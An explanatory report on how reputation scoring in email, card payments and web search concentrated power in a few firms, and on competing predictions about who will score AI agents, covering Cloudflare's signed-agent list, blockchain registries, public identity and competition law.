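# How reputation systems in email, payments and web search centralized power, and what that predicts for AI agents

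## What a reputation score is and why receivers use one

A reputation score is a number or category, computed from past behavior, that a receiver uses to accept, limit or refuse a party. The receiver is whoever decides whether to let a message, payment, page or agent through, such as a mail server, online shop, search engine or website. The scorer, which computes the score, can be the receiver itself or an outside firm.

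Receivers need scores because they deal with too many strangers to investigate each one. A village shopkeeper knows which customers pay their debts, and the customers know they will have to face the shopkeeper again. A mail server takes connections from machines anywhere in the world, and a spammer who annoys its users may never need anything from it later. Scores partly make up for this lack of familiarity by letting receivers look up a sender's past, which gives the sender a reason to behave well even toward people it will never deal with again.

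In email, card payments and web search, a few companies compute scores that many other parties depend on. Websites and payment firms have started to run similar checks on AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as browsing or buying, for a person or firm. People disagree about whether equally few companies will control trust scores for agents.

### Identification, scoring and decision

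When a stranger makes contact, the receiver has to determine who it is, how it has behaved, and whether to let it in. These are separate steps, and much of the imprecise talk about "trusted" senders and "verified" agents comes from confusing them.

Email shows the separation most clearly, because engineers have specified the steps as separate components. Borenstein and Kucherawy (2013) set out a general design in *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The sender's server attaches a DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature, which cryptographically ties the message to a domain name. On the receiving side, a verifier checks the signature and passes the domain name to an assessor, which queries a reputation service for a rating of that name. A filter then combines the rating with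 other evidence about the message and determines whether and how to deliver it.

The signature proves only that the owner of the name, or someone acting for the owner, sent the message. A spammer can buy a domain and sign every message correctly, so a valid signature doesn't show that the sender is trustworthy. Borenstein and Kucherawy note that bad actors adopt such signatures faster than good ones do, hoping that some receivers will "confuse identity authentication with identity assessment".

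In this design, a score consists of an assertion and a rating. The assertion is a claim about a party, for example that a domain sends spam, and the rating is a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for how much the scorer agrees with it. The standard does not specify how the scorer gathers its data or calculates the rating. The receiver gets the score from the scorer without involving the sender, who may never learn of the exchange.

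The receiver makes the decision, and two receivers can reasonably decide differently on the same score. Merchants who use the payment company Stripe can write their own rules alongside its fraud scoring. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* includes examples such as allowing every payment from the merchant's own call center and holding for review any prepaid card payment above 1,000 dollars. A receiver can also keep a blocklist (parties to refuse) or an allowlist (parties to admit), and either one can override the score.

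### Four receivers

Google's mail service, Gmail, scores the domains and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) that send it mail. Google therefore both assigns the scores and receives the mail. *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a Google help page for senders, defines four ratings, from "Bad" to "High". "Bad" means a history of regularly sending a high volume of spam, and Gmail rejects mail from such a sender or marks it as spam almost every time. "High" means very low spam rates and compliance with Gmail's guidelines. Gmail can also slow down mail from a badly rated sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines* are meant to help senders avoid these penalties. When a business's invoices or newsletters land in the spam folder, customers often never see them.

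On a shop's payment page, the shop is the receiver, and its payment company commonly scores the payments. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a score from 0 to 99 for each payment, based on hundreds of factors and on data from all the businesses in Stripe's network. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those that score 65 to 74, which it labels "elevated". A blocked payment never reaches the card network, so the customer doesn't get the goods and the shop loses the sale. If the shop accepts a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, the shop is responsible for it, not Stripe. The bank that issued the card can still decline a payment that Stripe has allowed. Card networks also judge shops by the fraud that passes through them.

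A search engine scores websites and their pages, and it is also the receiver, since it decides what to show. Much of search ranking depends on how well a page matches the query, which has nothing to do with reputation. The reputational part is based on the site's record, such as whether other sites link to it and whether its owner has tried to trick the ranking. A search engine can drop a site altogether, but more often it ranks the site low. Anyone who has the address can still visit, but most people who would have found the site by searching won't, and they have no way of noticing what they missed.

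**A website visited by an AI agent.** Many websites screen visitors through Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's *Glossary* defines a "bot score" from 1 to 99, where 1 to 29 means that a request probably came from software and 30 or above means that it probably came from a human. Lower scores are more suspicious, the reverse of Stripe's scale. According to Cloudflare, the website's owner then writes rules that block requests, allow them or test the visitor. The scorer and the receiver are therefore different parties. The bot score estimates whether the visitor is a machine, so strictly speaking it isn't a reputation score. Even an honest agent should get a low one.

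Cloudflare's "verified" status comes closer to reputation because it combines identification with conduct. To qualify, an agent must declare who it is in a way Cloudflare can check. One method is Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard by which automated software signs its web requests with a cryptographic key. The agent must also obey the site's published instructions to automated visitors and keep its request rate reasonable, and Cloudflare must not have caught it attacking sites or getting around their owners' wishes. When an agent is refused, the agent operator (the person or firm that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts) bears the loss, because the booking or purchase does not go through.

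Identity and permission checks and category-based blocks resemble reputation scoring of AI agents, but neither depends on an agent's past behavior. Know Your Agent (KYA) checks establish which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. A new agent with no history can pass them. Under a default announced in Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), websites that joined Cloudflare from September 15, 2026 block agents on pages that carry ads, unless the owner chooses otherwise. The block applies regardless of an agent's record, because the owner is assumed to want a human to see the ad.

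### Two kinds of error

A score can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate party or action that the receiver treats as abusive, such as a real customer whose card the shop refuses. The other error is abuse that gets through. Stripe's *How we built it*, an account of its fraud system by the company's engineers, describes fraud prevention as a balance between the two errors, since blocking good payments hurts both shoppers and merchants.

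The receiver has to draw a line somewhere on the scale, so reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose a shop gets ten payments with scores between 65 and 74, of which four are fraudulent and six genuine. With Stripe's default line at 75, all ten go through and the shop takes four losses. If the shop moves the line down to 65, it stops the four frauds but turns away six customers. No line within that band would work better, because fraudulent and genuine payments are mixed together there. Stripe likewise warns in its guidance on scoring card authorizations that blocking more payments lets less fraud through but increases false positives, and that blocking fewer does the reverse.

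Receivers have options between accepting and refusing. A shop can hold a doubtful payment for a person to review, or ask for 3D Secure, an extra step in which the cardholder confirms the purchase with the bank. A website can give a doubtful visitor a test. These measures turn some refusals into delays, but they take staff time, and some customers will give up halfway.

To reduce both errors at once, the scorer needs a score that separates the honest from the dishonest more cleanly, which usually takes more data. A scorer that sees more traffic detects abuse sooner and more accurately, an effect called the data scale advantage in this report. A card thief who tries one small shop after another looks like a new customer to each of them, but a company that processes payments for all of them can see the pattern. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, treats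 this as one way that centralization reinforces itself, because a central provider has data it can use to improve its service and others do not.

Scorers also have trouble finding out how often they are wrong, because a refusal tends to remove the evidence that would show it was a mistake. If Stripe blocks a payment, nobody learns whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Stripe therefore alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure false positives and collect data for later models. Gmail has a similar problem. Google calculates a sender's spam rate from complaints about messages that reached the inbox, so a sender whose mail all goes to the spam folder can show a rate of zero. Google tells senders that a sudden drop to zero after a period of high complaints is a bad sign.

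Borenstein and Kucherawy point out that a score can also be wrong because the scorer is biased or an attacker has taken it over. A score that is too high lets in spam and malware, while one that is too low leads the receiver to reject or delay good mail.

### Why a score needs a lasting identity

Borenstein and Kucherawy define reputation as the estimation in which an "identifiable actor" is held. The actor must be identifiable because a score has to attach to something that stays the same from one encounter to the next. For mail, that is a domain or an IP address, and for websites it is a domain. For payments, it can be a customer's email address or a card fingerprint, which Stripe adds to default blocklists when a shop refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent. For an AI agent, it might be a signing key.

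A reputation score fails if a party can escape a bad record by changing its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed a game in which strangers meet in random pairs and each may cooperate or cheat. Each player can see the history attached to the other's name. If names are permanent, full cooperation is stable when players punish only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and look exactly like an honest beginner, so players have good reason to distrust beginners. Friedman and Resnick proved that, once there are occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than treating newcomers badly for a while.

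An honest newcomer faces suspicion because dishonest users have come back under new names. Having no record is different from having a bad one, but receivers can't always safely treat the two differently. One of Stripe's sample rules requests 3D Secure for every new customer's payment that supports it. Google tells very low-volume senders that they send too little mail for it to analyze.

When identities are easy to create, one party can also create many of them to fake good ratings or bury bad ones, which is called a Sybil attack. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which argues that such attacks are almost impossible to rule out unless a central authority vouches for identities.

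With agents, it is not always obvious whose identity is the lasting one. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes agents that act for individual users but run on a shared browsing platform, which signs their requests. Cloudflare calls these agents "intermediary" and calls agents with a single, narrow operator "direct". An intermediary's signature identifies the platform but does not by itself identify the user who sent the agent, so a record built on that signature mixes the conduct of all the platform's users.

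### What "centralized" means

In this report, a scoring system is centralized when there are few scorers, many receivers or scored parties depend on them, and the rules are private. Nottingham's definition is wider and covers any internet function that one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from. Under either definition, a scoring system that runs on thousands of computers in dozens of countries can still be centralized, because a single company can run it under one set of rules.

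An open technical standard also does not prevent centralization. Anyone may run a mail server, and the protocol treats all servers alike. But each large operator filters mail by its own methods, and Nottingham observes that when a large operator rejects a small one's mail, the small one suffers badly and has "little recourse". Rejection by a small operator would have little effect on a large one.

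Scoring rules can be more or less private, and they can become more private. Google used to show senders their Gmail reputation ratings. In *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface*, it announced that it would retire them because most senders could not easily act on them, they changed slowly, and they could mislead, since reputation is one of many factors in delivery. Mailgun, which sends email for businesses, reports in *Gmail Reputation Data Is Dead. Now What?* that the ratings are now gone. Gmail still scores senders, but instead of ratings it shows them diagnoses and recommendations, some of them arguably more useful than a one-word grade. Scorers have a respectable reason for secrecy, because spammers would study published rules to evade them.

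Borenstein and Kucherawy write that receivers give up some control when they use an outside scorer, and suggest that they look for scorers who disclose something about how they compute their results. The receiver formally keeps the decision, but many will never change the default settings, and a shop that leaves Stripe's threshold at 75 is letting Stripe decide for it.

Centralization is not automatically bad. Nottingham gives card processing as an example of a complex and risky function that benefits from the expertise of a few specialized organizations, and a central body is also easier for the public to watch. Nottingham is most concerned about central providers that are hard to replace and accountable to nobody. For a scored party, much of that concern is about contestability, the practical ability to learn the reason for a bad score, object to it and get it corrected. With Stripe, for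 example, contestability differs between the shop and its customers. The shop can see a payment's risk level and some of the reasons for it, and can put a wrongly blocked customer on an allowlist for next time. These tools are in the shop's Stripe account, so a customer whose card was refused has to persuade the shop to use them.

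## Four predictions about trust scores for AI agents

AI agents became a mass-market product in 2026. Meta reported that 10 million people in the United States downloaded its agent app, Muse, within 40 days (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Shopping was the most common use, with purchases averaging over 200 dollars. Websites, shops and banks now have to decide which agents to let in, and writers on the problem predict different outcomes.

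Critics of the large internet companies expect a few private scorers to take control, as happened in email, payments and search. The companies expect to do much of the scoring and think this will benefit everyone. Blockchain developers and some researchers hope that open records, which an agent could take from one marketplace to another, will prevent lock-in. Identity specialists and competition lawyers mostly think the outcome depends on law and on public identity systems. Many of these people earn money from the outcome they favor.

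### Scoring will concentrate again

In 2025 Cloudflare introduced "signed agents", a list of agents that it recognizes by their cryptographic signatures. Its customers can allow or block the listed agents as a group. At launch, Cloudflare announced four outside members: ChatGPT agent, Goose (made by Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Other operators apply through a form.

An essay attacking the program appeared on Substack under the name Positive Blue. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* traces it to Jordi Montes, a programmer, and quotes it at length. Montes accepts that malicious agents exist and that websites need ways to identify them. He objects that one company keeps the list, so an agent must get that company's approval or "get treated like a trespasser". He wants any website to be able to check who sent an agent, and with what authority, without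 asking a particular company. Montes has built a service that lets agents make and accept payments, so he would gain if agents could move around freely.

Ingram thinks Cloudflare's motives are mostly good but still worries about its power. He recalls that the company once cut off KiwiFarms, a site known for vicious trolling. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called that decision dangerous even as he made it. Ingram argues that people who agreed with Prince then may not agree the next time.

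Nemethi (2025) makes a narrower case in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*. He calls request signing "the right long-term primitive" and objects only to the curated list that Cloudflare has built on top of it. Agent Community, which published the essay, isn't neutral either, because it has launched its own "Department of Machine Verification."

Together, the critics and the companies' own documents describe five forces that push scoring toward a few firms: the advantage of having more data, distrust of newcomers, rules set by whoever bears the loss, bundling with hosting or distribution, and secret criteria.

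Cloudflare's figures show the advantage of having more data. Its Precursor system watches how a visitor behaves throughout a visit. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, who work on bot detection at Cloudflare, reports that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in a single day across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites). Cloudflare is also preparing a detection model that keeps adjusting to the traffic it sees. A competitor could write similar software but would have much less traffic to learn from.

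Distrust of newcomers especially hurts agents because websites have long treated automation as a sign of abuse. A Google presentation to internet engineers, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), describes agents as "guilty by association" and concludes that they will need special treatment to succeed. Well-known agents are most likely to get it. Nemethi reports that operators must reach a minimum volume of traffic to join Cloudflare's list, and that Cloudflare removes inactive agents until their traffic resumes. An agent that does a few errands a week for a few hundred people could therefore fail to qualify even if it behaves perfectly.

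A website pays for the computing that a crawler uses, and a shop pays for the fraudulent orders it accepts, so each hires a scorer to protect itself. The agent operator isn't the scorer's customer. In payments, the card networks write the rules that divide fraud losses between banks and shops, and they now write rules for agents too. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the most valuable position in business payments as shifting toward whoever decides what the software may do.

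Bundling means that a website gets its scorer along with something else it wanted. Crawlbase (2026) notes that on July 1, 2025, Cloudflare accepted signatures into its verified bots program, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new domains, and opened a trial of charging crawlers for each page. Crawlbase argues that the timing was no coincidence, since a website can't bill a crawler it can't reliably identify. It estimates that Cloudflare sits in front of about a fifth of the web, "so a default is close to a rule". Crawlbase sells a service that gets crawlers past these defenses, but Nemethi, who doesn't sell one, likewise finds that signing works best for websites that use Cloudflare for checking, policy and analytics together.

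Secret criteria make it hard for an outsider to check a scorer's work or for an operator to take a good record elsewhere. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* explains that the system's behavioral signals go to Cloudflare's own detection systems and don't appear on customers' dashboards. Lee and Elmore also describe planned tools that would randomly block suspected bots or let them in, because consistent blocking teaches an attacker what to change. Another tool would show them fake prices. These tactics make sense against a thief, but an honest agent that Cloudflare misjudged would have no stable decision to object to, and its user might get a wrong price without knowing it.

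The critics think this could happen without bad intentions. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), a plan with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify for anonymous tokens that help humans and bots show that their traffic is not malicious. *The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) describes a "ratchet" that could make such tokens compulsory. At first a token only lets its holder skip a puzzle. As more visitors carry tokens, those without one look slightly more suspicious, and each website reasonably checks them a little harder. Eventually most websites turn them away, although no company or standards body decided that they should. The losers would include archives, researchers who scan the internet, and people using old computers or unusual browsers. Whoever is allowed to issue tokens would control access, and that was still undecided when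 the companies announced the plan.

It is less clear how much of this has happened yet. Nemethi argues from the program's design and gives no example of an honest agent that it shut out. Two of the first four outside members, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, sell products similar to Cloudflare's own remote browser. Their inclusion would be surprising if Cloudflare were using the list to shut out competitors.

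Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that a monopoly or oligopoly may come to control the agents themselves. If scoring also became concentrated, a few scorers would face a few very large agent companies. Those companies could bargain with the scorers in a way that small mail senders never could, but small agent operators would be no better off.

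### A few private scorers will do more good than harm

The companies' case starts from what happens without them. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that access to the web can have only two of three properties at once: it can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable. Decentralized, anonymous access, which Cloudflare regards as the web's normal condition, runs into Friedman and Resnick's problem of cheap pseudonyms. Websites can hold visitors accountable by making them log in, but then the visitors lose their anonymity. Keeping both anonymity and accountability probably requires a body that sets and enforces rules, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that provides both for visitors.

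If detection stops working, Cloudflare expects websites to require an account before showing anything, or to move their content into closed platforms and sell it directly to AI companies. By this argument, the alternative to private scoring is a web full of login pages, because the older web, where sites did little checking, is already disappearing.

Lee and Elmore add a fairness argument that distinguishes risk, the chance that a particular request is harmful, from trust, which a visitor builds up over time through reputation. In their example, someone rings a doorbell repeatedly late at night. A rule against ringing more than ten times would turn away a best friend, but a person who looks at the door camera would let the friend in. A scorer that keeps a long history can likewise admit an odd-looking visitor with a good record. It can also withdraw trust, and Cloudflare says it will remove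 verified status from agents that abuse that status.

The card networks make a similar case about shopping. Visa (2025) announced a protocol, developed with Cloudflare, to help merchants recognize approved agents, and listed bot defenses that mistakenly block legitimate agents among the problems to solve. Fraud systems treat speed and repetition as warning signs, and an honest shopping agent shows both. Visa's *From bot to buyer* concludes that merchants must be able to trust agents "or agentic commerce will not happen". PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026) reports that Chiro Aikat, Mastercard's co-president in the United States, expects trust and control to help determine whether shoppers adopt agents. So in the networks' view, merchants admit more agents when a recognized scorer approves them, and this benefits small merchants, who could never investigate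 agents themselves, as well as large ones.

These companies would be paid for the service, directly or through the transactions it makes possible. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, describes them as racing to shape AI shopping while many consumers still hesitate to let agents spend their money. Their numbers also need some care:

- Visa cited a rise of over 4,700 percent in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites within a year. This is a growth rate and doesn't show how large the traffic had become, or how much of it was abusive.
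- VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa prevented 40 billion dollars of fraud in the year to September 2023, nearly double the year before. That is good evidence that a large scorer can stop a lot of crime. It dates from before shopping agents were common, however, so it doesn't show how well Visa can tell a good agent from a bad one.
- Cloudflare has put automated traffic at about 58 percent of web requests. The essay on the trust oligopoly passes on an objection from Davi Ottenheimer, who found that the figure covers only requests for web pages proper. Counting all traffic on the same Cloudflare dashboard, humans still make about two-thirds of requests, and agents are the smallest category of bot.

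Cloudflare writes that "no single gatekeeper should control participation", and its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a format in which anyone could publish a list of agents' keys and any website could import several lists. Cloudflare also concedes two points to its critics. A system built to prove one fact about a visitor can come to require others, such as ownership of an approved device, which is close to the ratchet. New issuers of anonymous tokens will also struggle to establish themselves, because websites have no way to report back on how well the holders of an issuer's tokens behaved. Issuers that websites already trust therefore have an advantage, even in a system that Cloudflare wants to be open.

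### Open, portable reputation will prevent lock-in

Suppose an agent has completed a thousand orders without a complaint, and the only record of this is on one company's servers. If its operator moves to a competing marketplace, the agent is treated as a beginner. People who favor open reputation want to separate the record from the company, so that operators can change marketplaces without losing it. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer describes this as a choice between platforms' private rules and open protocols with portable identity, and sees the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as an early example.

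The most developed attempt is ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. Base's *Register and sign in your agent* says anyone can verify an entry without relying on a central authority. Base's *Agent registration* adds that a companion registry collects reputation signals that other agents can check before dealing with an agent. Base is a blockchain network and benefits when agents register there.

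In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue that in a fully decentralized market no single entity can be trusted with the log of past work. Signatures show that an entry is genuine, but they do not stop the log's keeper from deleting entries or leaving them out. Their design stores the bulky evidence off the blockchain and puts cryptographic fingerprints of it on the blockchain, so that tampering can be detected.

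Chishti and colleagues also reject using a single score for all kinds of work. In their invented example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, confirmed by automated tests, and ten security tasks checked only by automated scanners. Another has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85 percent success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. A client needs an audit of financial software that holds $10 million. A score that adds everything together would probably rank the first agent higher because of its long debugging record. Their system ranks the experienced auditor higher because it keeps a separate record for each kind of work and gives more weight to stricter checks.

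That argument supports better scores as much as open ones, and a private scorer could adopt the design now. The paper reports no trial of it. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge unsolved problems, including how a new agent gets its first job and how to stop agents and reviewers from conspiring to approve bad work. They suggest that newcomers could put up more collateral, which would favor those with money.

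*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers an agent that can do a task itself, pass it to a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows, choose an outside agent it already trusts, or try a stranger, each at a different cost and level of confidence. The paper lists reputation among the foundations of good delegation and notes that some tasks have results that are easier to check than others. A client can check a mathematical proof or formally verified code with little need to trust whoever produced it, so an open market in that sort of work could work with fairly weak scores. An open-ended research project is much harder to check and needs a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero work at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google, which itself scores mail senders and websites. They don't claim that open reputation would beat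 private scoring, only that agents will need some dependable way to trust one another.

Two other proposals would reduce lock-in without a shared record of conduct. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents make it affordable to connect services that were not built to work together, which weakens a platform's hold on its users, but it warns of new lock-in around particular agent frameworks. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an internet draft, argues that identifying every bot lets websites block misbehavior precisely but may damage the open web. It would instead let a bot prove that it belongs to an acceptable set of bots without revealing which one it is.

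### Law and public identity will decide

Birch tells merchants that for any order they need to know the same three things that Know Your Agent checks establish. Card networks have begun to establish the first, which agent is placing the order. Visa keeps a directory of agents, and according to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. Birch welcomes these programs but calls them "scheme-level answers". Registration shows that a network knows the agent, but it does not by itself give the merchant legally recognized proof of who is behind the agent that also works outside that network. He sees this as an identity problem and thinks the European Union's public identity framework could solve it.

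If that happened, a private scorer would lose part of its advantage. A merchant could check an unfamiliar agent's authority against a public credential and would know whom to sue if something went wrong. A bad agent also couldn't shed its record so easily, because its owner's legal identity would stay the same. CEPS (2026), a European policy institute, argues that no rule on agents' behavior is reliable until someone can identify and trace the agents. WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the EU base its strategy for safe agents on its identity wallets. WE BUILD is a consortium that works on those wallets, so the recommendation isn't surprising.

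Public identity systems are also far from complete. The nearest thing to a worldwide identifier for firms is the Legal Entity Identifier, which regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) counts just over three million of these identifiers, against more than 625 million businesses in one commercial database. Most firms that have one are required to by their regulators. A legal name also reveals nothing about conduct, so merchants would still want a score from somebody.

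Competition law could constrain the scorers directly. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's AI Gatekeepers Could Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) reports the view of Anant Raut, a lawyer at Zaiger Linden Roberti & Pepe, that the next dispute may be about which agents the platforms allow through checkout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI and consumer markets*, rates this a high risk for dominant companies in Britain. Its list of suspect conduct includes restricting rival agents and setting discriminatory conditions for access to data. Both law firms sell advice on such risks. The French competition authority issued an opinion on competition among AI agents, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, and the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* notes a joint statement that British regulators published in October on protecting people and businesses in an economy of agents. Neither the opinion nor the statement obliges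 a scorer to admit anyone. People who expect law to decide the matter are assuming that firmer measures will arrive before merchants and websites have settled on their scorers.

### Where the predictions part

All four camps think receivers need some way to tell good agents from bad ones, and none defends a single company as the permanent judge. They disagree on five questions, and the history of email, payments and search is relevant to each.

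- **Did scoring cause the concentration?** Gmail and Google Search might have grown large because people liked them, and only then acquired the data that made their scores so good. In that case scoring agents need not create new giants, though it could still strengthen the existing ones. The pessimists need scoring itself to have done a good part of the work.
- **Who bears the errors?** The companies count the fraud they stop. Their critics count the honest parties they turn away, who are harder to find because a refused agent simply goes somewhere else or gives up. The balance between the two depends on how many false positives there are and on whether the same small operators suffer them repeatedly.
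- **Can a scored party challenge its score?** Concentrated scoring is much less worrying if a wrongly refused agent can learn why and get the mistake corrected. Appeals are also where the critics and the lawyers come closest. The essay on the trust oligopoly asks for many independent issuers and an appeals process for anyone refused a token.
- **Can open systems work?** An open registry has to survive Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. If the only registries that survive are those with a strict curator, the result may look a lot like Cloudflare's list under different ownership.
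- **Are agents like the parties that others have scored before?** A mail domain or a shop usually has a fairly steady character. An agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight, so the agent's past may be a poor guide to what it will do next. On the other hand, an agent acts for somebody, and a receiver that can find out who that is has something to rely on besides the agent's record.

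## How email sender reputation works and where mailboxes have moved

Email began with no reputation scores. SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), the 1982 standard for carrying mail between servers, also had no way to authenticate senders. In *Not that simple* (2023), APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, attributes the growth of spam to this gap, which let anyone relay mail through a server.

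An email relay accepts a message from a stranger and passes it on toward its destination. While the internet was small, administrators relayed mail for one another as a courtesy. In the 1990s, spammers began sending one message with a list of thousands of recipients to other people's servers, which sent out the copies, and the operators of those servers were blamed for the spam.

### Shared blocklists

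To fight spam, administrators began sharing what they knew about its sources. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie started the Real-time Blackhole List, a list of internet addresses whose owners sent spam or tolerated it. The operators of ORBS, another early list, tested servers and listed those that relayed mail for strangers, even if no spammer had used them yet. Spamhaus, now the best-known blocklist operator, started in 1998.

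The lists spread partly because a lookup takes very little computing. It uses the domain name system (DNS), which computers already use to turn names into numerical addresses. For example, when a server at 192.0.2.10 connects to deliver mail, a receiver that uses the list blocklist.example reverses the four numbers, adds the list's name and looks up 10.2.0.192.blocklist.example in DNS. It reverses the numbers because a domain name puts its most specific part first and an IP address puts it last.

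If the address is on the list, DNS returns a dummy address such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number can indicate the reason for the listing. If it isn't, the lookup returns an error meaning that the name doesn't exist. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, so the receiver can refuse the message before the sender transmits any of it.

None of this required a large company. Anyone could publish a list, a receiver could combine several, and a sender could run the same query to check whether it was listed. A popular list still had a lot of power, since one entry could cut a sender off from every network that used the list. Spamhaus still lists addresses in bulk. In December 2026, SMTPedia, an email news site, reported that Spamhaus had listed about 150,000 hijacked addresses announced by a network posing as the telecoms company NTT.

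Lists of IP addresses are weaker now that addresses have become easy to replace. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has about 340 trillion trillion trillion of them. Spamhaus, in *How does email reputation work?* (2022), writes that criminals can now burn through addresses "like paper", and that the reputation of domains and content matters more than that of IP addresses for reaching the inbox. As with other easily replaced identities, the remedy was to attach the record to something harder to replace.

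### Proving which domain sent a message

Domains are better to score, but plain SMTP lets a sender write any domain in the "From" line. Three standards address this problem.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner lists in DNS the IP addresses allowed to send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the connecting server is on the list. The check applies to the return address for undeliverable mail, which readers rarely see. DKIM, the signature described earlier, also shows that nobody altered the signed parts in transit.

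DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the domain in the "From" line. Suppose a fraudster sends mail with bank.example in the "From" line and crook.example as the return address. The fraudster owns crook.example and has listed the sending server there, so SPF passes. DMARC fails, because neither SPF nor DKIM has passed for bank.example. In its published DMARC policy, the bank asks receivers to do nothing about mail that fails ("none"), to treat it as suspicious ("quarantine") or to refuse it ("reject"). The bank can also ask receivers to send it reports.

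Legitimate mail can fail these checks too. A forwarding server isn't on the original sender's SPF list, and mailing lists often alter messages in ways that break signatures. Domain owners therefore have a reason to choose "none". Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* analyzes the public mail settings of the million most popular domains each day. In July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, but only 46.9 percent of those were set to have receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was "none" with no request for reports, which Berezin considers useless.

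### The providers' private scores

Once receivers could tie mail to a domain, they could keep a much better record of each sender. Spamhaus dates the change to about 2010, when reputation systems became the usual way to filter spam.

Yahoo's *FAQs* list the reputation of the IP address, the domain, the links in a message and the server's network among the factors Yahoo uses. The network's reputation can hurt small operators in particular, because someone who rents a server from a cheap hosting company takes on part of the reputation of the company's other customers. Google likewise warns that when several senders share an IP address, the behavior of any one of them affects the reputation of all.

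Volume matters because a sudden jump is typical of a hijacked computer. Google limits how much mail it accepts from each domain and each IP address within a given period. If a shared IP address reaches its limit, every domain that sends from it has to stop sending. Google therefore tells senders to start small, write first to their most engaged recipients and avoid abrupt changes such as doubling their volume. Spamhaus says this "warm-up" matters because early impressions of a sender last.

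Complaints come from recipients who mark a message as spam. Spam traps, another source of evidence, are addresses that no real person uses, so mail to them suggests that the sender bought or scraped its list, or never cleans it.

Engagement means whether recipients act on the mail. Spamhaus counts it among the main drivers of reputation and says senders have usually measured it by opens, clicks and purchases. Google says it does not track open rates, so it must measure engagement by other signals. It also says mail from someone in the recipient's contacts is less likely to go to spam.

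Spamhaus writes that neither mailbox providers nor reputation companies like itself reveal all the variables that determine a sender's reputation. It also says that a reputation is deliberately made much easier to ruin than to repair.

An amateur could run a useful blocklist from reports and a few spam traps, but these scores depend on complaint and engagement data. That data comes from people using their mailboxes, so the company with the most mailboxes has the most of it. Yahoo will send a domain's owner a copy of each message from the domain that Yahoo users report as spam, which helps the sender but not a competing filter. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for exchanging reputation data might have let receivers pool their knowledge, but it never caught on.

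### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo turned part of this private judgment into published requirements. Google requires every sender to Gmail to use SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection and matching DNS records for the sending server. Those who send more than 5,000 messages a day must have SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, though the DMARC policy can be "none". The domain in their "From" line must match the one that passed SPF or DKIM, and their marketing mail must include a one-click way to unsubscribe.

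Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as a domain that sends "close to 5,000 messages or more" to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours, counting all its subdomains together. A domain that reaches this threshold once is permanently a bulk sender. The requirements do not cover mail to Google Workspace, the paid service for organizations.

Google tells senders to keep the share of mail that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. For a newsletter that reaches 5,000 Gmail inboxes a day, those limits are 5 and 15 complaints. For one that reaches 200, a single complaint is 0.5 percent. Google hides some data on low-volume days to protect users' privacy, and it does not explain how it adjusts for such small numbers.

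Mail that fails authentication may be delayed, refused or sent to the spam folder. Google also denies mitigation, its help with delivery problems, to senders whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3 percent or who lack a DMARC record or one-click unsubscribe. Google says complaint rates above 0.1 percent already hurt delivery.

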